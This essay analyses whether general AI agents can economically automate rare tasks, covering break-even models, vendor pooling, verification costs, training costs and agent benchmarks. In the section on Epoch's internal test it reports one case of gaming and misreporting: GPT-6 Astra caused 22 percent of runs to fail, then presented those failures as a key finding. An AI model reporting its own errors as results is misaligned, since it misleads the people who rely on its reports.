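W is the firm's wage bill for the task, and δ is the part of the task that depends on sight. An AI system of accuracy a saves a share r(a) of that visual work and costs κ(a). A more accurate system saves more labor but costs more, so the firm stops paying for more accuracy when another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar of wages.

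To get r(a), the authors measure how much uncertainty the system removes, using the entropy measure that van der Aalst applied to process logs. If a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 260 species, a system that narrows the list to three has done much of the work in this sense. In symbols,

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

where H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the picture, H_AI is what remains after the system has looked, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker has. If the system does as well as the worker, r is 1 and the visual work is fully automated.

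This assumes that the time a person spends is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. Reaction-time experiments since the 1950s support this for quick choices. It is less obviously true of longer work, because a biologist given a list of three possible species may still have to study the whole photograph.

Accuracy is cheap to improve at first, but the final improvements often cost more than they are worth. To estimate these costs, the researchers trained a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. For a simple yes-or-no judgment, a small system saved 80 percent of the visual labor. Four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation raised this to 91 percent. With 500 categories to tell apart, the same upgrade raised the saving from 35 to 75 percent.

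For individual firms, automation was worthwhile for tasks that account for 10.8 percent of the pay for visual work. Full automation accounted for 2.4 percentage points and partial automation for 8.4. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, mostly because nearly all firms are small.

### Why 23 percent became 11

The two models measure different things, so the drop from 23 to 11 percent does not show that AI became less economical between 2024 and 2026.

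| | Svanberg and colleagues | *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the tool must match | The worst a worker could do and keep the task | The typical accuracy of current workers |
| Work that counts | The whole task | Only the visual part |
| Complexity | Number of categories | Number of categories and number of separate judgments |
| The firm's options | Full automation or none | Full, partial or none |
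| Worth automating, firm by firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| Worth automating, one tool for the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

The first three differences probably lower the later estimate. Typical workers make fewer mistakes than the worst acceptable ones, so the tool has to be more accurate. Counting only the visual part of a task reduces what each tool can save, while the engineers cost the same. Inspecting a truck before a trip, for example, involves about 20 separate judgments, such as whether the oil and washer fluid levels are right, and the system has to get each one right. Allowing partial automation has the opposite effect, because it adds tasks that would be too expensive to automate fully, but the later paper counts only the share of labor that the system saves.

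*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a task's volume affects AI's cost advantage over people. Its model separates the fixed cost of training a vision system for a task from the cost of each use, and is fitted to US firms' adoption of computer vision in 2023. In the model, AI's advantage varies because some tasks are inherently easier for a machine and some offer more volume over which to spread the training cost. Volume accounts for most of this variation, roughly three-quarters in the March 2026 draft and about 63 percent in the abstract posted in May 2026.

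This strongly supports the idea that low volume keeps specialized vision tools out of much of the work they could do. But the three papers are not independent. Wensu Li and Neil Thompson worked on all of them, and the later vision-task study takes its task list and engineering costs from the earlier one. All three are also about software that sorts images. Researchers can predict the cost of accuracy unusually well for such software, but nobody has done the same for merging pension rights.

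Lashkari and colleagues also project that falling computing prices will bring computer vision to 23 percent of firms by 2035. Those firms, mainly large ones, would account for 60 percent of all employment. Cheaper computing does little to reduce engineering costs, which were the largest item in the bakery's case. Coding agents might cut those costs much further.

### One vendor, many customers

Firms often buy specialized tools, although everything so far has assumed that each firm builds its own. Vendors build payroll, tax and accounting software once and sell it thousands of times. A household may need a particular tax form once in ten years, but if millions of households are in the same position, someone will write software for it. On this view, the long-tail argument is mistaken because tasks that are rare for one office are often common worldwide, and specialized vendors, rather than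 general agents, will handle most of them.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if a single system did each vision task for the entire US economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88 percent of the pay for those tasks, up from 23 percent, with no improvement in the technology. Most of the gain comes from sharing a tool within one fairly narrow industry. In the later model, the share is 96.7 percent with a tool for each such industry and 99.6 percent with one for the whole economy. Full automation accounts for 95.8 of those 99.6 points, because with enough customers even the last gains in accuracy are worth their cost.

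Vendors of this kind already exist. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, mentions a diamond-classification tool from the company NavTech and a self-driving platform run by the chipmaker Nvidia. Stigler's theory predicts more such vendors as the market grows.

This is the best argument against the second premise, and it succeeds for a good deal of work. How much depends on the cost of serving each additional customer. Brookings emphasizes the cost of last-mile customization, but selling the tool also costs money. Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blog's figure that as few as 20 percent of pitches for business software succeed. That is thin evidence, but no vendor gets every customer. Fontenay and Hogendorn, who study how firms divide up production, find that coordination failures can prevent a shift to specialist suppliers even where it would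 be efficient.

A small addition to the break-even formula captures this. Let N be the number of customers and s the yearly cost of selling to each one, connecting the tool to its records and supporting it. The tool then pays only if each customer has at least

n* = (s + F/N) / (w − c)

instances a year. Take a job that occupies a clerk for four hours at $30 an hour, so that w is $120. Keep F at $60,000 and c at $1, and suppose that s is $500.

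| Customers | Instances each customer needs per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 508 |
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 4.2 |

The requirement falls sharply over the first hundred customers. After that, the fixed cost hardly matters, and the requirement settles at s / (w − c). A university that handles one dead professor's royalties a year would never be worth serving at these prices, even if every university had the same problem. If s were $100, the requirement would fall below one case a year and a vendor could serve them all. Tax software reaches people who use a form once a decade partly because s is close to zero, since customers type in their own figures and nobody has to connect the software to anything.

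The 88 percent in the Brookings summary applies only if vendors keep prices competitive. The summary warns that high fixed costs could leave some industries with a single supplier. A monopolist may charge almost as much as customers now pay for the labor, which leaves them little reason to switch.

Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected pooling to be slow. In their simulations, automation spreads substantially within a decade if each tool's market grows by 20 percent a year, but takes several decades if the market grows by only 5 percent.

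### Pooling across firms and pooling across task types

A vendor spreads the cost of one tool over many firms that share a task, which helps when the task is rare within each firm. A general agent is supposed to spread the cost of one system over many different tasks, which would also help with tasks that only one firm has.

| How often the task comes up | Example | Who can recover the cost of a specialized tool |
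|---|---|---|
| Often within one firm | Checking ingredients at an industrial bakery | The firm itself |
| Rarely in each firm, often across all of them | An unusual but standard tax form | A vendor, if each customer is cheap to serve |
| Rarely anywhere | Merging pension rights from one particular set of countries | Nobody |

Some tasks in the middle row belong in the last one. The costume attendant's check is an example. The standard changes with every production, so a tool trained for one would be useless for the next, even though the market looks large because theaters everywhere do the check. Recognizing spare parts is similar, because every manufacturer has its own parts. A vendor could build a separate recognizer for each manufacturer, but it would pay most of the fixed cost each time. Firms may also refuse to share the data a vendor needs for training, in which case each firm would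 have to build its own tool or do without one.

The remaining tasks are the same everywhere but save each customer less than s. These are the most promising for a general agent. If an office pays $500 a year to connect an agent to its records and uses it for 200 different odd jobs, the connection costs $2.50 per job. With 200 specialized tools, the office would pay $500 for each. This comparison assumes that one connection serves all 200 jobs, and the agent would cost more if the office needed others.

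A vendor that already sells a university its personnel system can add a module for foreign pensions without a new sales call or a new connection, so it too shares s across tasks. But it still has to build each module and recover F from the customers who use it. A suite of narrow tools can therefore cover rarer tasks than separate products can, though not jobs that come up a few dozen times a year worldwide.

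The two models' figures for pay that was not worth automating even with one tool for the whole economy, 12 percent and 0.4 percent, don't measure the size of this last group. The task list left out work that needs new criteria each time, and the calculation treated each entry on the list as the same task wherever people do it. Both choices remove the jobs that are hardest to pool.

### Common errors in the arithmetic

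The most common mistake is to assume that automating a task saves money just because a tool can do it. In the 2024 study, 36 percent of US jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 percent included one that was worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of total pay, and those worth automating accounted for 0.4 percent. Firms would save less than that 0.4 percent, because they would still have to pay for the tools.

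Leaving out upkeep is another. In the example at the start, ignoring the $30,000 of yearly maintenance lowers the calculated break-even volume from 2,070 to about 1,035, so a firm with 1,500 instances a year would build a tool that loses money. In the model of Svanberg and colleagues, maintenance makes up nearly 40 percent of the engineering cost over five years, before any retraining. Changing how often the model needs retraining had little effect on their overall result, but it can matter a great deal for a rare task, since forms, rules and products change however seldom anyone uses the tool. If the pension rules change every year and the case comes up once a year, someone has to update the tool before every use, so the cost of each update can't be spread over several uses.

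Finally, national volume is meaningful only if the task is the same in different firms. O*NET puts reading X-rays and reading ultrasound images into a single entry, but a system that finds broken bones may be no help in finding tumors. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge this and also describe the opposite error, in which a doctor and a nurse who read the same X-ray appear under two occupations, although one system could serve both. Anyone multiplying one office's case by the number of offices in the country should first check whether a tool built for that office would work in another without new data or new code.

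## Working out what a general agent costs on a rare task

The third premise of the long-tail argument is that most of a general agent's cost is shared across tasks. Whether this is true depends on how much each new type of task and each use adds to the cost.

### Paying for generality once

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticized Drexler's picture of many separate AI services, in which, as Barnett understood it, developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. He argued that this might have made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but is extremely wasteful once a model needs about 10^25 arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately. Developers can instead train one foundation model and adapt it to each task with a little more training.

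Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to any task costs another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, automating m tasks costs

1,000 × m separately, or 999 + m with the general model.

The first task costs the same either way, but automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion if each is done separately and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. If companies pay for each task separately, they start with the most profitable ones and reach the others slowly. If they rely on a general model, they can automate almost nothing until it exists and almost everything soon afterward. Barnett added that the change might be less sudden, because generality comes in degrees.

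The figures are hypothetical, and the $1 billion for adaptation matters most for rare tasks. Barnett's examples were translation, stacking boxes and driving, all very common tasks. Nobody would spend even $1,000 adapting a model to one university's patent royalties. The saving also depends on how the cost is split between the general model and the adaptations. If the general model cost $100 billion and each adaptation $900 billion, automating a hundred tasks would cost $90.1 trillion, only about a tenth less than automating them separately.

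Barnett expected some specialization to survive because general models cost more to run. A developer could shrink a translation model until its quality began to drop, whereas a model doing a chief executive's job might need all its generality. Running costs vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a set of strategy and operations problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 3 cents and scored 12 points lower.

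If the cheaper model's quality were good enough, using it would save about $3.4 million a year for a company with a million such tasks, but only $3.45 for an office with one. Lower running costs are therefore a reason to specialize for frequent work, but they hardly matter for rare work. Firms can also cut running costs without specializing, since DeepSeek's model is itself general. Another option is to use a large model at a lower effort setting. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as much text at its highest effort setting as at its lowest.

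Barnett also predicted that only a few companies would supply foundation models, because training a leading one is so expensive. This has mostly been correct. The top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test of long office projects, come from five companies, with ten from Anthropic and the rest from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Kimi. Barnett also thought that a company whose models were far behind would have effectively no market share, but DeepSeek's prices suggest that a weaker model can still compete by being cheaper. Competition makes suppliers pass the savings from sharing on to buyers.

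### The costs that remain

A buyer still has to fit the agent to each type of task and pay for every use.

| When the office pays | What it pays for | Example: a dead professor's patent royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Once per task type | Instructions | Explaining how the university divides royalties |
| Once per task type | Context | Finding the patent agreement and any similar past cases |
| Once per task type | Access | Letting the agent into the finance system |
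| Every use | Computing | Running the model while it reads, plans and writes |
| Every use | Checking | A clerk's time comparing the result with the documents |
| Every use | Expected error | The chance of a missed mistake times the cost of fixing it |

As with the computer-vision tools, most of the set-up cost is people's time. At $30 an hour, $200 buys nearly seven hours of explaining, searching and arranging permissions.

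Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. (A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.) An agent works in many short turns and rereads its earlier work at each one, but rereading stored text costs only $0.20 per million tokens. A job with 500,000 tokens of new reading ($4), 10 million of rereading ($2) and 100,000 of writing ($4) would therefore cost $10 in computing.

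Measured costs for large office jobs are similar. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers tasks that involve thousands of files and end in a report, presentation or spreadsheet. In July 2026, these cost $10.41 to $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5 at its three highest effort settings, and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 took about 26 to 36 minutes per task. On a broader mix of Artificial Analysis tests, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $3.76, each at its most expensive setting.

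Prices per token are a poor guide to these totals. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable's score on the company's main index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. Token prices also go out of date quickly because, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, the price of a given level of capability falls rapidly.

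### What checking costs

Checking a general agent's work often costs more than running the agent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, a model that fast can speed up the work by a factor of at most 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6, even if its drafts are perfect.

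Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39 percent of the time. If the expert redoes all the other tasks from scratch, the work becomes 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5's actual speedup is between 1.12 and 3.6 times, depending on how many of the weaker drafts are good enough and how long the rest take to fix. Newer models should be nearer the upper limit, but they can't exceed it by much unless reviewing gets faster or people review less.

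Lijo also models how long a sensible worker should check. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, finding an error takes h minutes on average, fixing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is q × e^(−V/h). Another minute of checking is worthwhile until that chance falls to

q₀ = h / (D − R),

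which takes h × ln(q/q₀) minutes. If the agent's error rate is already below q₀, checking doesn't pay at all.

In Lijo's example, h is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and D is ten hours, so q₀ is about 0.85 percent. The table below also assumes that 10 percent of drafts contain an error and that the checker earns $30 an hour. The second column changes only the time it takes to find an error.

| | Familiar job | Unfamiliar job |
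|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an error | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time spent checking each draft | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Drafts with a missed error | 0.85% | 5.1% |
| Cost of checking, fixing and missed errors | $9 | $26 |

The agent is equally good at both jobs. The clerk spends longer checking its work on the unfamiliar one but still misses six times as many errors, because much of the extra time is wasted. Including $2.50 for computing, each use costs about $12 for the familiar job and $28 for the unfamiliar one. If a person can do the unfamiliar job for $30, the agent saves only about $2.

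### Why rare tasks are often the hardest to check

According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time needed to evaluate AI work in research depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence there is for it, how much the researcher knows about the subject and how much harm a mistake would do. The first three probably make rare office work slower to check, because a clerk has few earlier cases for comparison. Complexity also adds to the work. In software engineering, *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) notes that routine code may need very little checking, while complex business logic can take several rounds of review and rework.

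*Some Simple Economics of AGI* expresses part of this in a formula:

cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before the true result becomes known, and S is the checker's stock of experience. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, but a mistake in merging pension rights may go unnoticed until someone retires. The university could hire a pension lawyer to check the work, which would raise S. It would also raise w, so the check might be quicker without being cheaper.

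Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who had a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster. They also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

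Frequent tasks also let an office learn when to stop checking. If an agent makes no errors in k checked drafts, its error rate is below about 3/k, with 95 percent confidence. Lijo calculates that an office needs 352 correct drafts in a row on that kind of task to show that the rate is below 0.85 percent. An office with 10,000 salary changes a year could collect these in about two weeks, but one with a single patent estate a year would need 352 years.

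An office could reasonably count 352 different odd jobs as one kind of task only if the agent were about equally reliable on all of them, and the office doesn't know whether it is. An agent's supplier could instead gather evidence from many customers, but only for jobs that recur across them.

Agents can reduce the amount of output people must review by citing their sources and saying how confident they are. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, found that people had to review all the output of a tool with no confidence signal, but only 49 percent if the tool gave citations and stated its confidence. But a reviewer still needs to know how confident the agent must be before they can skip reviewing an output, and for a rare task there may be too few past results to work that out.

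Another model could do the checking at much lower cost. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, some with a planted error. When 30 percent of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer was told so, no errors got through. When he told the reviewer that only 3 percent were wrong, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5 percent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. An automated reviewer therefore needs a realistic estimate of the error rate, which nobody has for a job that comes up once a year.

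Some rare tasks are easy to check. A clerk can see whether a set of payments adds up to the right total, and a foreign tax office may reject a wrong form within minutes. For these tasks, using an agent can cost little more than the computing.

### Comparing the agent with a tool and a person

The specialized tool's break-even example can now include an agent. All the figures are illustrative, though the $12 is consistent with the estimate for a familiar job.

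| | Fixed cost per task type per year | Cost per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $0 | $30 |
| General agent | $200 | $12 |
| Specialized tool | $60,000 | $1 |

If n is the number of instances a year, the agent is cheaper than a person when 200 + 12n < 30n, or when n is above 200 / 18, about 11. It is cheaper than the tool when 200 + 12n < 60,000 + n, or when n is below 59,800 / 11, about 5,400. Without the agent, the tool would become cheaper than a person at about 2,070 instances a year. The agent therefore takes over some work that would otherwise have gone to the tool, as well as work that would have gone to people.

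The patent royalties fall below the lower limit. The work takes a clerk four hours and costs $120, while setting up the agent would cost $200 alone. The agent could still be worthwhile if the set-up were much smaller. With an hour of briefing, an hour of checking and $10 of computing, the job would cost $70. For work this rare, the agent has to rely on connections and permissions that the office has already paid for.

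How much work falls between 11 and 5,400 instances depends on how frequency is distributed. Take 10 million instances a year, spread over 100,000 task types according to Zipf's formula, f(r) = C / r^s. For an exponent s of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up 1/r for all ranks from 1 to 100,000. The sum is 12.09.
2. Divide 10 million by 12.09 to get C, which is about 827,000. This is the number of instances of the most common type.
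3. Find the ranks at the two limits. A type occurs 5,436 times a year at rank 827,000 / 5,436, or about 152, and 11.1 times at about rank 74,400.
4. Add up 1/r again as far as each of those ranks. The sums are 5.60 and 11.79.
5. Divide the difference, 6.19, by 12.09. The agent's range holds about 51 percent of all instances.

For other exponents, the sums use 1/r^s, and the ranks at the limits are (C/n)^(1/s).

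| Exponent s | Ranks where the agent is cheapest | Tools' share of instances | Agent's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 102 to 100,000 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 153 to about 74,400 | 46% | 51% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 136 to about 23,600 | 73% | 24% | 3% |

(Shares may not add up to 100 because of rounding.) Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 cuts the agent's share by more than half, and nearly all of that lost share goes to specialized tools. The purchase orders in van der Aalst's data had an exponent near 1, but the exponent for the whole economy could be inside or outside this table's range.

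With an exponent of 1 and no agent, specialized tools would do 54 percent of instances and people would do the other 46 percent. So without the agent, people would do most of the 51 percent of instances that it now does.

That result is sensitive to the agent's costs on rare work. If the set-up cost per type were $2,000 instead of $200, the agent's share would fall from 51 to 32 percent. If set-up stayed at $200 but each use cost $28 for types that occur fewer than 100 times a year, the share would fall to 33 percent. In both cases, people would do about a fifth of all instances instead of 2 percent.

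Ten million instances at $30 each are $300 million of work a year. That volume would fit a very large organization, or a supplier that could set up the agent once for all its customers. If a thousand offices each had to pay the $200 themselves, each would need 11 instances a year of its own to justify the expense, and the agent would do much less of the work. The calculation also assumes that every instance takes a person the same time. If rarer jobs take longer, as the evidence on working hours suggests, the agent would save more on each one and could profitably do some jobs that come up only a few times a year.

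### Whether the shared cost is really shared

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, questions whether today's models are as general as this reasoning assumes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies are training skills into their models one at a time. A supply chain builds practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He notes that people don't have to rehearse with every piece of software they might need.

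Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and it would not be worth building a training pipeline for one lab's macrophages, then another for its next small task. In his view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a training pipeline.

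If Patel is right, the seemingly shared cost of a general agent is partly a sum of costs for separate tasks. A supplier would have paid to train the agent separately on spreadsheets, browsers and expense reports, then sold those abilities together. The agent would still be useful for all of those tasks, but a job outside them would need further training.

The costs of this training are partly known. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful strategies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use practice environments and reported that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A practice copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. One such copy may support hundreds of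 tasks.

Running the training costs extra. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Mechanize builds such tasks and argues that cheap ones cost more in the end, so it has an interest in a high figure.

Using these estimates, a developer might teach a model one skill with a $20,000 environment and 100 tasks that each cost $1,000 to make and $2,400 to run. The total would be $360,000, more than twice the $150,000 cost of building the specialized tool in the earlier example. The number of tasks is a guess, and training on one skill may improve others. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that developers look for tasks that share common skills, but one founder said that training on math tasks doesn't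 transfer very well to other abilities.

### Training once for every user

The obvious reply to Patel is that a developer has to teach the model the skill only once, and then every user has it. If people use the skill a million times, the $360,000 adds 36 cents to the cost of each use. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. He also expects sharing knowledge between copies to be one of AI's great advantages.

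But vendors of specialized tools rely on the same pooling, and it has the same limit here. If a job comes up only 1,000 times over the model's life, the training adds $360 to the cost of each one, and no developer would pay for that training. Patel answers that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company or situation, and that AI systems still lack a reliable and efficient way to learn them.

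Spending on training data shows that developers consider it worthwhile to teach many skills directly. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. Mercor, which hires experts to train and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier. About 91 percent of it came from foundation-model companies, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information's account of a financial document. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune to build training environments (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

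Much of this work is specific to one profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that AI developers hire lawyers, doctors and engineers to teach and grade their models. Chinese developers buy similar services. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, though this covers much more than practice environments.

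These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The direct cost of teaching individual skills is therefore a small part of the total, which seems to support Barnett, though some of the computing bill pays for practice on those skills. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks costing $2,000 each, it would have 500,000 tasks, and Mechanize's estimate implies another $1.2 billion for computing. At $200 each, the same $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks, and the computing would cost $12 billion.

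None of these figures separates broad skills, such as using a browser, from skills that matter for only one type of task, so we can't tell from them what share of a model's cost is task-specific. They do show that developers have not been relying on general ability alone.

Developers are also becoming more selective about the training data they buy. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the training-data industry in China, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an app. A complete record of how someone does a task can cost about 10,000 yuan. Model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, test whether it improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. A developer that does this will first teach its models skills that have many potential users, as a maker of specialized tools would.

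### Learning on the job

An agent could avoid the cost of special training by learning each local task as it goes. Patel argues that AI companies are contradicting themselves, because training models in all these skills beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and human-like AI is not close if they won't. The contradiction is weaker than he suggests, since a company might reasonably pay for training that earns money this year even if a better method will replace it in three years. Practice on enough different tasks might also make a model quicker to learn new ones.

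Current agents can learn in a limited way during a job by reading instructions, examples and corrections. Models are also getting better at handling unfamiliar situations. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn to act in interactive environments they haven't seen before. This is evidence that models can do more than developers have specifically trained them to do. But the test environments are artificial and very different from a lab with its own way of preparing slides.

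Learning that lasts from one job to the next is harder to assess. The projects in AA-Briefcase run over several simulated weeks, but models currently start each task without their own earlier submissions. A human employee would remember what went wrong in earlier weeks. Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning during 2026, but thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

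For the biologist's lab, the difference would change the set-up cost. If she could teach an agent to recognize her macrophages by correcting it on a few dozen slides, set-up might take an hour or two of her time. If the agent needed its own training pipeline, its set-up cost would be closer to that of a specialized tool. With the other figures in the three-way comparison unchanged, an agent that cost more than about $37,000 a year to set up would not be the cheapest choice at any volume. People would be cheapest below about 2,070 instances, and the specialized tool would be cheapest above that.

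## Testing general agents on varied work and against specialized systems

The cost comparison so far assumes that the agent's work is good enough to use. The fourth premise of the long-tail argument is that this is true even for jobs the agent wasn't specifically trained to do. To test this, some researchers give general agents many different jobs and grade the results against a professional's work. Others compare a general agent with a system built for one domain.

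### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

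Each project has a written brief, the starting files and a freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

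In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5 percent of projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8 percent. Manus's successes were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. Many failures were basic, with about 36 percent of the agents' submissions incomplete and 18 percent containing corrupted or unusable files. Failures included videos that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mainly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

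Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high effort setting, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for the previous version of Fable. The projects are varied, and the researchers keep 230 of the 240 private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is therefore good evidence that general agents have become much more capable at varied computer work.

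The index is weaker evidence about rare work. The researchers found most projects by advertising in categories from the freelance platform Upwork, and the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Work in these categories can be varied without being rare. Logo design, for example, is a common job even though every logo is different. The researchers also looked for unusual work by hiring freelancers whose work fitted none of Upwork's categories and by contacting people who had posted unusual digital work online. This search produced only about 40 projects. With a pass rate near 40 percent, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points in either direction, so an agent could be noticeably worse at unusual work without the difference showing in these results.

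The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and every brief contains enough information to finish the project. A clerk handling a dead professor's patents has no such brief, and spends much of the afternoon finding out whom to ask and what the university agreed with the professor.

### Everyday work at one organization

An employer can instead test agents on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using five categories of work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

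That does not mean they completed 65 percent of the tasks, because Epoch would have rejected every output or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

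The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style. This weakness is worrying for rare work, where an office may have only two or three past cases to offer as guidance.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models, none of which met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. So a top score on a general measure does not guarantee work that a particular employer would accept.

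The test makes the models look somewhat worse than they are because it drops tasks once a model can do them, which leaves only tasks that models fail. Before the October round, Hong and her coauthors removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch chose tasks that it does often, but some of them are probably rare everywhere else. AI developers have little reason to train a model on one small organization's chart style, and the models' difficulty with it suggests that their general ability does not yet extend to every local convention.

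### Whether ability rises everywhere at once

If AI learned one kind of task after another, developers would reach the rarest tasks last. If progress improves performance on all tasks together, AI gets better at rare tasks without anyone working on them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in its title for these two patterns, but defines them by how long a task takes, not how rare it is. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length. In a rising tide, success increases more gradually on short and long tasks alike.

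The researchers started with the O*NET list of occupational tasks and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the worker's time. For each task, they wrote two sample assignments and gave each assignment to five models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. The results draw on more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 tasks.

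The researchers then fitted the curve

Pr(success) = Λ(α + β × log₁₀ T),

where T is the time a person needs for the assignment, and Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They estimated it at −0.31, so if models succeed on 60 percent of tasks of one length, they succeed on about 52 percent of tasks ten times as long. When they fitted such a curve to 170 research and programming tasks from the evaluation group METR, β was −1.08, which would cut 60 percent to about 34.

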